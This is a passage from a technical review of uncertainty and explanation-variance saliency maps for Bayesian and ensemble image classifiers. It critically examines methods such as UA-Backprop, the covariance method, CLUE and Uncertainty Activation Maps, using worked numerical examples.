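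The ratio has the advantage of reflecting the uncertainty of the weight rather than the brightness of the pixel. In the linear example with a weight of 3 ± 0.5, a white pixel contributes 3 ± 0.5 and a dark grey one 0.6 ± 0.1. The standard deviations differ by a factor of five, but the ratio is 0.17 for both pixels.

The ratio causes problems where the mean is close to zero, as it usually is in the background. The last column of this table shows a modified ratio from Chen and colleagues, $\sigma_i/(|\bar R_i|+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is a small positive constant, here 0.05.

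| Pixel | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Modified ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's ear | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Background | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Neighbouring background | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.20 |

In absolute terms, the ear's importance varies five times as much as that of the background pixels. But its coefficient is 100 times smaller than that of one background pixel and 1,000 times smaller than that of the other, even though the means of these two pixels differ by less than 0.001. If software stretches this map to the full range of brightness, a few background pixels will be bright and the cat will be black. If a background pixel's mean is −0.001, its coefficient is −10. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels an importance of exactly zero in every network, so their coefficient is undefined.

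The constant $\kappa$ keeps the ratio from exploding, but the result depends on its value. With $\kappa=0.5$, the ratios are 0.05 for the ear and 0.02 for the background, so the order reverses. A coefficient-of-variation map is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the value of $\kappa$ or hides the pixels whose mean is negligible.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro computed these maps for CIFAR-10 pictures and for faces labelled with expressions. They used four sources of posterior samples: ensembles, dropout, DropConnect (which switches off individual weights instead of units) and Flipout (a form of variational inference). They found that the maps from Guided Backpropagation varied less than those from Integrated Gradients, and concluded that Guided Backpropagation gives "highly confident" explanations. This inference is questionable because Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation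 tests of Adebayo and colleagues. A method that hardly responds to the weights will vary little between posterior samples, and an edge detector, which ignores the weights, would have an explanation variance of zero.

### Insertion and deletion in order of disagreement

The same paper evaluates the maps with two pixel-removal tests. Deletion removes pixels from the picture in the order of their brightness on the map and records the class score. The area under the resulting curve should be small, because removing important pixels should lower the score early. Insertion starts with a noisy picture and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro ran each test twice, once in the order of the mean map and once in the order of the standard-deviation map. These are the averages of their figures over the ten CIFAR-10 classes:

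| Samples and saliency method | Insertion, mean order | Insertion, deviation order | Deletion, mean order | Deletion, deviation order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, Guided Backpropagation | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble, Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Dropout, Guided Backpropagation | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

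The two orders perform almost equally well, and the deviation order is slightly better at deletion for Integrated Gradients. Pixels whose importance varies most between networks affect the class score about as much as pixels with the highest average importance. One likely reason is that larger importance values tend to vary more, as in the example of two maps that differ only in scale. A pixel's brightness on a standard-deviation map is therefore not a reason to ignore it.

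The scores don't show whether the standard deviation is a good measure of uncertainty. To test that, one would have to check whether the mean map is less accurate where the deviation is high.

The paper also concludes from the scores that the explanations are best for frogs and worst for dogs, citing high insertion and low deletion areas for frogs. The figures for ensembles with Guided Backpropagation contradict the claim about deletion. In the mean order, frogs have an insertion area of 0.86, but their deletion area of 0.65 is one of the worst, while dogs have the best deletion area of all ten classes, 0.41. Both areas are probably high for frogs because the networks give that class a high score whichever pixels are missing.

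### Randomisation tests for explanation variance

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye adapted the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues to the standard-deviation map. They reason that a network with random weights, or one trained on shuffled labels, has lost information, so its explanations should be more uncertain. In the weight test, the standard deviation should rise as they randomise more layers, starting near the input. In the label test, it should be higher after training on shuffled labels than after training on the true labels.

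On CIFAR-10, they used a small convolutional network with dropout. They did not compare the size of the standard deviations directly. Instead they computed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, between the maps before and after randomisation. The label test gave these values:

| Saliency method | SSIM of the mean maps | SSIM of the standard-deviation maps |
|---|---|---|
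| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.894 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.252 | 0.510 |

The paper counts both methods as passing, but a similarity of 0.894 doesn't justify this for Integrated Gradients. The criterion was that the standard deviation should rise. SSIM stays the same if the two images are swapped, so it can't distinguish a rise from the corresponding fall.

Even as a measure of change, 0.894 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two networks trained on the true labels from different random starts might have standard-deviation maps that are no more similar than this. Large areas close to zero in both maps can also raise the index.

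In one of the paper's own examples from the weight test, uncertainty even fell rather than rose, unless the result is an effect of how the maps were scaled for display. For Integrated Gradients, both the mean map and the standard-deviation map become almost blank as more layers receive random weights. The evidence for Guided Backpropagation is somewhat better, since its standard-deviation map changed more, and in the example picture the values were visibly higher after training on shuffled labels.

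A second experiment measured the standard deviations directly. It used Guided Backpropagation and LIME to explain a small network that predicts California house prices from eight numerical features.

| Source of samples | Guided Backpropagation, weights | Guided Backpropagation, labels | LIME, weights | LIME, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Dropout | pass | fail | fail | pass |
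| DropConnect | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Flipout | fail | fail | fail | pass |

Only ensembles passed the tests consistently. With Flipout, the standard deviation consistently fell as more layers became random. Dropout failed two of four tests, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that it always passes.

The weight test may favour ensembles. If each member receives its own random weights, the members stop resembling one another and their explanations diverge. Dropout, DropConnect and Flipout each start from one network, so all their samples share the same randomised layers and their explanations need not diverge.

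The variance can even fall. Suppose a network computes $f(x)=vwx$, and only the last weight $v$ varies between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gradient is $vw$, so if training gave $w=2$, the gradient's standard deviation is 1. If randomisation replaces $w$ with 0.3, the standard deviation drops to 0.15, although the network has lost what it learned. In the housing experiment, the random sampling methods also acted only on the last layer, so smaller gradients could explain the result for Flipout.

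The expectation behind the tests may therefore not always hold. A failure shows that low explanation variance doesn't guarantee a sound explanation, since the variance can stay low in a network that has learned nothing. But the variance may still be computed correctly, because the samples may really agree.

### Percentile maps where the right region is known

Two studies from 2026, the Laplace study and *A Unified Framework*, compared summary maps with the known position of each disturbance. Both used electrical signals, not images, and relied mainly on maps made by covering parts of the signal.

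*A Unified Framework* used an ensemble of five small networks. The next table gives results for the seven types of disturbance that don't fill most of the signal. Overlap compares the highest-ranked points with the true region and is 1 for a perfect match.

| Summary | Overlap with the disturbance | Share of relevance inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 5th percentile | 0.27 | 0.19 |
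| 95th percentile | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The variance map located the disturbances worst, but its purpose is to show disagreement. For interruptions, where the voltage drops almost to zero, the coefficient of variation had an overlap of 0.33, compared with only 0.11 for the mean map. Chen and colleagues attribute this to disagreement between the networks near the start or end of the interruption. High disagreement can therefore coincide with the event itself, depending on the type of event.

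In the study with the Laplace approximation, the 5th percentile raised the share of relevance inside the disturbance from 0.671 to 0.691, averaged over all 15 disturbance types. The share rose from 0.58 to 0.64 for sags but fell from 0.34 to 0.32 for interruptions. The same percentile from dropout (0.654) or an ensemble (0.642) was worse than the single network's map. In *A Unified Framework*, by contrast, averaging an ensemble's maps increased the overlap from 0.26 to 0.30. The two studies used networks of different sizes, so neither establishes a general ranking of the sampling methods.

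Chen and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 300 signals in the Laplace study. The 5th-percentile map had the same area as the single network's map, 0.294, while the mean map's area was lower, and therefore better, at 0.263. The 5th-percentile map was better at locating the disturbance, but no better at ranking parts of the signal by how much the classifier's output depended on them.

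## Maps that assign the classifier's uncertainty to pixels

Variance and percentile maps describe how much the explanation of a class score differs between networks. An uncertainty map instead assigns each pixel its contribution to $U(x)$, the classifier's uncertainty about the whole image, which can be measured by predictive entropy or mutual information.

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, give a practical reason to make such maps. When a classifier is unsure, its top class may well be wrong, and chance factors such as random initialization may have determined it. They therefore recommend an ordinary explanation when the classifier is confident and an explanation of its uncertainty when it is not.

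A pixel's "part" in the uncertainty has no agreed definition. Some maps measure how sensitive $U$ is to the pixel, and others divide $U$ among the pixels. One method instead shows how the image would have to change for $U$ to fall.

### The gradient of the entropy

The simplest construction, the entropy-gradient map, treats the predictive entropy $H$ as Simonyan and colleagues treated the logit:

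$$M_i=\left|\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\right|,\qquad \nabla H=-\sum_c \ln\bar p(c)\,\nabla\bar p(c)$$

The second formula follows from the definition of entropy because the probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. Differentiating the mutual information instead of the entropy gives an epistemic version, and differentiating the expected entropy gives an aleatoric one.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a forerunner of this map. According to Antorán and colleagues, this earlier method averages the absolute gradient over all test examples, which gives one value per input feature for the whole dataset. These values are useful for tables with columns such as age or income, but less useful for photographs, because the same pixel can show an ear in one picture and the sky in the next. The map for a single picture therefore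 omits the average.

Srinivas and Fleuret's shift argument does not affect this map, because the entropy depends only on the probabilities. The map's values are sensitivities and do not add up to $H$.

### UA-Backprop

Wang and colleagues found that plain gradients of an uncertainty are often tiny and produce scattered dots. They wanted a map with positive values that add up to the uncertainty, computed from gradients that do not vanish before reaching the pixels. Their method, UA-Backprop, works backwards from the uncertainty to the probabilities, then to the logits and finally to the pixels.

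The first step divides the uncertainty among the classes. For mutual information, the share of class $c$ is

$$U_c=-\bar p(c)\ln\bar p(c)+\frac1S\sum_{s}p_s(c)\ln p_s(c)$$

These shares add up exactly to the mutual information, because entropy is a sum over classes. None of them can be negative. For the two networks that give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the mutual information is 0.637, and "cat" and "dog" account for 0.319 each.

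The second step passes each class's share to the logits, separately for every network. The fraction of class $c$'s share that goes to logit $k$ in network $s$ is

$$a^s_{c\to k}=\frac{\exp\big((\delta_{ck}-p_s(k))/\tau_1\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big((\delta_{cl}-p_s(l))/\tau_1\big)}$$

where $\delta_{ck}$ is 1 if $c=k$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\delta_{ck}-p_s(k)$ is the derivative of the probability $p_s(c)$ with respect to the logit $z_{s,k}$, divided by $p_s(c)$. The temperature $\tau_1$ is a setting that the user chooses. Logit $k$ then receives $U^s_k=\sum_c a^s_{c\to k}U_c$.

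With $\tau_1=0.55$, the value that Wang and colleagues use for colour pictures, the network that is 99 per cent sure of "cat" sends 51 per cent of the cat share to the cat logit and 49 per cent to the dog logit. It sends 97 per cent of the dog share to the dog logit. The cat logit receives 0.17 in total and the dog logit 0.47, so this network's part of the map mostly shows pixels connected with "dog", although the network predicts "cat". If $\tau_1$ were close to zero, each logit would receive 0.319, and nothing in the networks determines which of these divisions is right.

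The third step requires a map $m^s_k$ for every logit of every network. Wang and colleagues make these maps with FullGrad, take absolute values and apply a softmax across the pixels, so that each map is positive and adds up to 1. The uncertainty map is their weighted sum:

$$M(x)=\frac1S\sum_s\sum_k U^s_k\,m^s_k(x)$$

We can prove completeness by summing over all pixels. Each map $m^s_k$ adds up to 1, so the total is the average over networks of $\sum_k U^s_k$. The fractions $a^s_{c\to k}$ add up to 1 over $k$ for each class $c$, so this average equals $\sum_c U_c = U$.

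The proof doesn't depend on what the class maps show. If we replaced all of them with an even grey, or with an unrelated photograph, scaled to add up to 1, the result would still add up to 0.637. The total is correct only because Wang and colleagues, who describe the uncertainty as "fully attributed", normalised the fractions and the maps. In Integrated Gradients, by contrast, the total follows from the calculus of the function being explained, so an error in the gradients would usually produce a wrong total.

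The softmax across pixels never returns exactly zero, so even a pixel with no influence on the classifier receives a share of the uncertainty. This contradicts the requirement that irrelevant features get zero, which Wang and colleagues say their method meets. The softmax also makes the contrast of the map depend on a second temperature, $\tau_2$. If the raw values run from 0 to 1, then at $\tau_2=0.3$, the setting for handwritten digits, the brightest pixel gets 28 times as much as a pixel with a raw value of 0. At 0.02, the setting for colour pictures, a pixel with a raw value of 0.9 gets less than 1 per cent as much as the brightest one.

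The shift argument applies to UA-Backprop, though not to the entropy-gradient map. Adding the same function to all of a network's logits changes the class maps $m^s_k$, and the change does not cancel in the sum because the weights $U^s_k$ are all positive.

### The covariance method

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, measure uncertainty by the variance of the networks' outputs. Suppose network $s$ has the output $f_s$, and its saliency map assigns the value $R_{s,i}$ to pixel $i$, with $f_s=\sum_i R_{s,i}$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its terms, so

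$$\mathrm{Var}_s(f_s)=\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_s(R_{s,i},R_{s,j})$$

The result is a table with one entry for every pair of pixels. Each diagonal entry, where $i=j$, is the variance of one pixel's contribution. An off-diagonal entry is positive if two pixels' contributions rise and fall together from network to network, which spreads the outputs further apart. It is negative if one contribution tends to be high when the other is low, which brings the outputs closer together.

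Bley and colleagues derive this table by writing the variance as a weighted sum of products of two networks' outputs. If the networks are linear, each product consists of terms such as $x_1x_2$, which belong to a pair of pixels rather than to either pixel alone. The entry for pixels $i$ and $j$ is then the covariance of their weights multiplied by $x_ix_j$. A pixel therefore adds to the uncertainty on its own only if it is not black and its weight differs between the networks.

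A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and a table of about 2.5 billion entries, which nobody can look at. The usual heat map keeps only the diagonal. The following case shows what this can do. Two networks look at a picture of two pixels, and their saliency maps are (3, 0) and (0, 3). The covariance table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.25&-2.25\\-2.25&2.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Both networks output 3, so the predictive variance is 0, and the four entries do add up to 0. But the diagonal map gives each pixel 2.25, so it shows two bright pixels as sources of an uncertainty that does not exist. This could happen if one network recognised cats by their ears and the other by their whiskers, and both were equally sure that the image showed a cat.

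The diagonal can also understate the variance. With the maps (1, 1) and (3, 3), the outputs are 2 and 6 and their variance is 4, but each pixel has a variance of 1, so the diagonal adds up to only 2. The other 2 comes from the covariance between the two pixels. If 100 pixels of an ear all varied identically, the diagonal would contain 1 per cent of the variance. Neighbouring pixels often vary together, so the fraction of the variance on the diagonal can depend on the picture's resolution.

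The diagonal map is the same as the explanation-variance map. It correctly divides the predictive variance among pixels only if the contributions of different pixels are uncorrelated or their covariances cancel.

Bley and colleagues also propose a summary that keeps the covariances. It divides each off-diagonal pair equally between its two pixels, so each pixel receives the sum of its row:

$$M_i=\sum_j\mathrm{Cov}_s(R_{s,i},R_{s,j})=\mathrm{Cov}_s(R_{s,i},f_s)$$

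These values add up to the predictive variance, and the right-hand form avoids computing the whole table. In the example with maps (3, 0) and (0, 3), both pixels get 0, as they should. A pixel can also have a negative value, meaning its contribution offsets differences between the networks. Bley and colleagues nevertheless prefer the diagonal because it did better when they removed features in the order of the map. They suggest that the covariances hold only close to the original input and become misleading as more features are removed.

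The off-diagonal entries can be informative too. In a forecast of German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020, Bley and colleagues found a strong interaction around midnight between high renewable production and low demand, which a diagonal map would have shown as two separate causes. The interaction led them to identify the difference between demand and renewable production, which other power stations have to supply, as a main driver of the uncertainty.

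For pictures, they trained five networks to classify faces as male or female on data without hats, then continued training with the hat pictures that had been left out. On the 100 test pictures whose uncertainty fell most, the diagonal map had attributed much of the original uncertainty to the hat, and the amount attributed to the hat shrank after the extra training. The same happened in a second experiment with eyeglasses. The maps showed the gap that the experimenters had created, although the extra training raised accuracy only from 98 to 98.3 per cent for hats.

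In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) apply the method to classifiers. They explain the variance of the predicted class's probability and define the uncertainty map as the diagonal. This variance measures how much the networks' probabilities differ. If every network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero, so the map is empty even though every network's prediction is uncertain.

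The covariance identity holds only if each saliency map adds up to its network's output. Schiller and colleagues rule out methods that rely on random sampling, such as LIME, and consider Integrated Gradients suitable. However, the values of Integrated Gradients add up to the output minus the output for the baseline. For example, the networks $2x+3$ and $2x-3$ have a predictive variance of 9 for every $x$, but with a baseline of 0 their maps are identical, so the covariance is zero. The maps leave out the networks' disagreement at the baseline. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient similarly leaves out the part of the output that comes from the network's bias terms.

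### Changing the picture until the uncertainty falls

Antorán and colleagues' CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) searches for an image that is similar to the input but about which the classifier would be confident. The difference between the two images is the explanation.

The search needs a generative model, which is a network trained to produce realistic pictures. Antorán and colleagues use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers $z$, and its decoder $\mu(z)$ turns such a list back into a picture. Starting from the code of the original picture $x_0$, CLUE changes $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

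$$\mathcal L(z)=H\big(\mu(z)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert\mu(z)-x_0\rVert_1$$

The first term is the classifier's uncertainty about the decoded picture, measured by entropy, though any differentiable measure of uncertainty can replace it. The second term sums the absolute pixel changes, which keeps the new picture close to the old one. The search runs for at most 35 steps.

Without the generative model, changes that mean nothing to a person could easily lower the uncertainty. In an example from Antorán and colleagues, one step along the entropy gradient turns a digit into a noisy picture with low entropy. CLUE instead redraws the lower part of the digit so that the digit becomes a plausible example of its class.

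The heat map displays $|\Delta_i|\,\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change CLUE makes to pixel $i$. Squaring the change while keeping its sign suppresses small reconstruction errors, but it also exaggerates contrast. Changes of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, so their ratio grows from 4 to 16. A bright pixel is one that CLUE changed a lot. The values measure differences in brightness, so they do not add up to the uncertainty or show how much each change lowered it.

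The map also contains the generative model's errors. When Antorán and colleagues passed uncertain digits through small autoencoders, the decoded digits had much lower entropy even before any search. The resulting maps highlighted strokes that the autoencoder could not reproduce, whether or not those strokes had confused the classifier. Larger autoencoders made the changes smaller without affecting the final entropy. CLUE users should therefore check how uncertain the classifier is about the image's plain reconstruction.

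There may be several ways to remove the classifier's uncertainty about an image. A digit between a 4 and a 9 could become a clear 4 or a clear 9, and the two solutions mark different pixels. The formula above allows either, because Antorán and colleagues switched off a term that would keep the prediction similar in their main experiments. They suggest repeating the search from slightly different starting codes. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) builds on this idea with δ-CLUE, which collects a set of solutions within a fixed distance of the original code, and GLAM-CLUE, which summarises the changes for practitioners.

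Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, convert the difference into shares of the entropy. They start from Integrated Gradients applied to $H$, but its usual baseline, a black picture, causes a problem. The three-pixel classifier gives a black picture a probability of 0.5 for each class, an entropy of 0.69, while the entropy of the example picture is 0.37. The pixel values would therefore add up to −0.33. They would explain why the classifier is less uncertain about the example picture than about a black one, which is not what the user asked.

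Perez and colleagues replace the black picture with a realistic one that resembles the original, belongs to the same predicted class and has an entropy close to zero. They find it by a search through the codes of an autoencoder. Then they move in a straight line from its code to the code of the original picture and decode every point on the way, so that the path runs through plausible pictures. The share of pixel $i$ is

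$$A_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the confident picture to 1 at the original. A short straight path from the decoded picture to the original corrects the reconstruction error. Positive values mark pixels whose change along the path raised the entropy, and negative values mark pixels whose change lowered it.

As with Integrated Gradients, the shares add up to the difference between the two ends of the path, which here is the entropy of the original picture minus that of the confident one. This sum matches the original's entropy only approximately, because the confident picture still has a little entropy and the computer evaluates the integral at a limited number of points. This approximate completeness follows from the entropy function and does not require rescaling the map.

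However, the same total can be divided among the pixels in different ways. Suppose the entropy near a picture is $x_1x_2$, and both pixels go from 0 to 1. If they change together, each gets a share of 0.5. If $x_1$ changes first, the entropy stays at zero until $x_2$ changes, so $x_2$ gets the full share of 1. Both maps are complete because their shares add up to 1. The autoencoder determines which path the method takes, so two equally good autoencoders can give different maps. Perez and colleagues report that varying the autoencoder made a negligible difference to performance, but individual maps may have changed more than the average scores did.

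### Missing and conflicting evidence

The Uncertainty Activation Map (UAM) of Jeong and colleagues needs neither posterior samples nor a generative model. It uses a single evidential network, whose outputs are amounts of evidence $e_k\ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. From these it computes a belief for each class and a vacuity, which measures missing evidence:

$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{E},\qquad u=\frac{K}{E},\qquad E=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1)$$

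The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1, and the expected probability of class $k$ is $(e_k+1)/E$. Dissonance measures conflict between beliefs. If only two classes have nonzero belief, dissonance is twice the smaller of those two beliefs.

| Evidence for cat and dog | Expected probabilities | Beliefs | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
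| 18 and 0 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities, although the network found no signs of any class in the first and strong signs of both animals in the second.

To get a map of vacuity, Jeong and colleagues make a FullGrad map for every class and rescale each to run from 0 to 1. With $G_k(i)$ for the rescaled value of class $k$ at pixel $i$, the vacuity at that pixel is

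$$u(i)=1-\sum_k b_k\,G_k(i)$$

The dissonance map considers every pair of classes whose beliefs exceed 0.1. At pixel $i$, the pair $j,k$ contributes

$$\left(1-\frac{|G_j(i)-G_k(i)|}{G_j(i)+G_k(i)}\right)\cdot\frac{G_j(i)+G_k(i)}{2}\cdot\frac{b_j+b_k}{2}$$

provided that both maps are above zero there, and the method averages over the pairs. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the first denominator to avoid division by zero.) The first factor is large if the two maps have similar values, the second if both are bright, and the third if the network has strong beliefs in both classes.

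In one example, the classifier assigns a photograph of a cat a belief of 0.35 in "cat" and 0.37 in "dog", with a vacuity of 0.28 and a dissonance of 0.70. At a pixel of the face where both class maps have the value 0.8, the formula gives a dissonance of 0.29. If the dog map had the value 0.2 there, the dissonance would be 0.07. In the published map, the bright area covers the face and upper body, which cats and dogs have in common.

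The vacuity map is harder to interpret. A pixel has a vacuity of 0.28 where both maps reach 1, and a vacuity of 1 where both are 0. The second value does not depend on the beliefs, so an empty wall behind a cat has a vacuity of 1 even if the network recognises the cat with a belief of 0.9. In effect, the vacuity map is a combined saliency map with light and dark reversed. It marks pixels that supplied no evidence, whether or not we should expect evidence there.

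Neither map divides the classifier's uncertainty about the image among its pixels, and rescaling each class map to between 0 and 1 destroys FullGrad's completeness. Jeong and colleagues point out that vacuity and beliefs add up to 1 at every pixel, but this is only because the formula defines vacuity as 1 minus the sum of the beliefs.

The dissonance map can miss a conflict between separate objects. Another photograph shows the Statue of Liberty and a parachutist. The network has no class for statues, and it assigns a belief of 0.47 to "parachute" and 0.33 to "church". The parachute map covers the parachutist and the church map covers the statue. Jeong and colleagues say that the dissonance map locates the conflict on these two objects, but by their formula, a pixel that belongs to only one class map has a dissonance of zero. Any bright areas must come from places where the class maps overlap.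 That overlap may be weak, since stretching the map to the full colour scale would make even a weak overlap look strong.

A more basic objection is that the labels show how often each class occurs but not how much evidence a picture contains. The network gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5 whether its evidence for them is 9 and 9 or 900 and 900, but the vacuity is 0.1 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second. If the training loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, both fit equally well. The vacuity then depends on the rest of the training procedure, such as a penalty on evidence, and need not reflect how many relevant pictures the network was trained on.

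For their evaluation, Jeong and colleagues added distorted pictures to the training data, including randomly rotated ones, with labels that express maximum uncertainty. They then rotated a handwritten 9 from 0 to 180 degrees and found high vacuity throughout. Training had already taught the network to be uncertain about rotated pictures, although they present the result as a validation on unfamiliar ones.

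A second evidential network trained from a different random initialization might also output different amounts of evidence, and the first network's vacuity does not measure that difference.

Jeong and colleagues also note that the beliefs come from the whole picture and the method only distributes them across pixels. A dog's face alone might produce a belief of 0.9 and its half-hidden body a belief of 0.3, but this kind of map would not show the difference. The researchers suggest cutting the picture into 50 to 100 regions and running the network on each, which would take one pass per region.

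### Cost, assumptions and type of uncertainty

| Map | Type of uncertainty | Main requirement | Work per picture | Sum of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy gradient | Total (or either part) | Several posterior samples | One backward pass per sample | No fixed meaning |
| UA-Backprop | Total, epistemic or aleatoric | Posterior samples and two temperatures | One map per class and sample | The uncertainty, through normalisation |
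| Covariance, diagonal | Variance between networks | Maps that add up to the output | One map per sample | The variance only if the covariances cancel |
| Covariance, row sums | Variance between networks | Maps that add up to the output | One map per sample | The variance |
| CLUE | Any differentiable measure | A good generative model | A search of up to 35 steps | No fixed meaning |
| Path integral of Perez and colleagues | Entropy (or either part) | A good generative model | Two searches and many gradients | The entropy, approximately |
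| Uncertainty Activation Map | Vacuity and dissonance | A network trained to output evidence | One map per class | No fixed meaning |

Wang and colleagues state that UA-Backprop needs a single backward pass, but their formula uses a separate map for each class of each network. An ensemble of five networks therefore needs 50 maps for ten classes and 5,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. One pass per network cannot replace these maps, because the formula applies the absolute values and the softmax to each map before adding the maps.

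UA-Backprop was still the fastest of the four methods they timed. It took 0.46 seconds for a small colour picture, compared with 3.6 for SmoothGrad, 4.1 for a variant of Integrated Gradients and 18.4 for CLUE. But they allowed CLUE up to 500 steps, while Antorán and colleagues stopped at 35, so the real gap with CLUE may be smaller.

Someone who wants to know why the networks in an ensemble disagree about a picture can use the row sums of the covariance table, which take almost no extra computation because they need only one saliency map per network. When the networks agree on an ambiguous picture, the variance is close to zero, so a map of the expected entropy is more suitable. CLUE is worth the extra computation if the user wants to see what a clearer picture would look like and the generative model can reproduce the original.

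A heat map can show which pixels make a classifier uncertain without showing what it is about them that does so. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) therefore look for recurring visual patterns, called concepts, in patches of images the classifier is uncertain about, and measure how strongly each concept affects the uncertainty. In their example, a classifier labels a white wolf as a Samoyed, a white sled dog. The concepts behind the prediction are a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, and those behind the uncertainty are a wolf's head, fur and legs. Heat maps of the prediction and the uncertainty could mark nearly the same parts of the animal and miss this difference. However, people named the concepts by looking at example patches and deciding what they had in common.

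## Whether an uncertainty map marks regions of low confidence

Papers that show both kinds of map often describe the saliency map as showing the features that distinguish the classes, and the uncertainty map as showing where the classifier lacks confidence. Kose and colleagues describe their maps of deepfake detectors this way, and their uncertainty map is the plain gradient of the predictive entropy. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the goal of uncertainty attribution as finding the "most problematic regions" of the input.

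A classifier has no separate confidence value for each region, so the contrast can't be literally true. It could still be true in a looser sense, if some regions cause the uncertainty and the map picks them out. That requires three premises:

- **Location.** The classifier's uncertainty about a picture comes from particular regions of the picture.
- **Detection.** The entropy gradient is large in those regions.
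- **Difference.** The resulting map contains information that a saliency map lacks.

The Difference premise is the easiest to test because it is a matter of algebra, and the same algebra helps with the other two.

### With two classes, the entropy map is a saliency map

Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs, and let $p$ be the probability of "cat" averaged over the posterior samples. The predictive entropy is $H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, and the chain rule gives

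$$\nabla H=\ln\!\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\Big)\,\nabla p$$

The logarithm is the same for every pixel, so the entropy-gradient map is the gradient of the averaged probability, which is a Bayesian saliency map, multiplied by a single number. If $p$ is 0.9, the map's value at every pixel is multiplied by about −2.2. The two maps become identical once software takes absolute values and stretches each map to the full range of brightness. They also rank the pixels in the same order, so a pixel-removal test that uses this ranking can't distinguish them.

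This holds for any number of posterior samples and any way of obtaining them. With two classes, the entropy depends only on $p$, so a pixel can change the entropy only by changing $p$. The identity also follows directly from the entropy gradient that Perez and colleagues give for any number of classes.

The identity applies to any detector that only separates real pictures from fake ones. If such a detector's uncertainty map and saliency map look different, it is usually because the saliency map explains another quantity, such as the class score in what *SmoothGrad* (2017) calls a sensitivity map. A mean of score gradients can look quite different from the gradient of the averaged probability, to which very confident networks contribute little. Grad-CAM differs even more. Testing whether the entropy adds anything requires comparing its gradient with the gradient of the same averaged probability.

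Defenders of the Difference premise can reply that the identity applies only to the gradient at a single picture. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and the factor $\ln((1-p)/p)$ varies along the way, changing sign where $p$ crosses 0.5. If the network responds to different pixels at different points on the path, the map for the entropy need not be a multiple of the map for $p$. Perez and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the entropy of a cat-and-dog classifier. In one photograph, the regions that raised the entropy included a leash and a human hand, which plausibly explains why the classifier was uncertain.

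The premise also holds in regression, where this kind of sensitivity analysis began. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* tested the idea on artificial data from the formula

$$y=7\sin(x_1)+3\,\big|\cos(x_2/2)\big|\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The input $x_1$ determines the shape of the curve and $x_2$ determines how noisy it is. The analysis correctly linked the aleatoric uncertainty to $x_2$, which has no effect on the expected value of $y$. A regression model can separate the two because its prediction and the spread around it are different quantities. In a two-class classifier, $p$ determines both the predicted class and the entropy.

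### What more classes add

With three or more classes, the entropy gradient is $-\sum_k \ln p_k\,\nabla p_k$, and it can differ from the saliency map of the predicted class. To see where the difference comes from, let $p$ be the probability of the most likely class, and let $R$ be the entropy of the other classes after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Then

$$H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)R$$

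$$\nabla H=\Big(\ln\frac{1-p}{p}-R\Big)\nabla p+(1-p)\,\nabla R$$

The part with $\nabla p$ is again the saliency map of the predicted class, multiplied by a single number that is never positive. The part with $\nabla R$ is new and marks pixels that affect how probability is divided among the other classes.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The table shows how quickly they change as each of two pixels becomes brighter.

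| Pixel | Cat | Dog | Fox | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.194 |
| Tail | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.110 |

The tail pixel is black on the saliency map for "cat" but clearly visible on the entropy map. So the Difference premise is true here, although the extra information is about what the animal might be if it is not a cat. Someone who has the probability gradients for all three classes learns nothing new from the entropy map, because it is a weighted sum of them.

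### The map goes blank when the classifier is least certain

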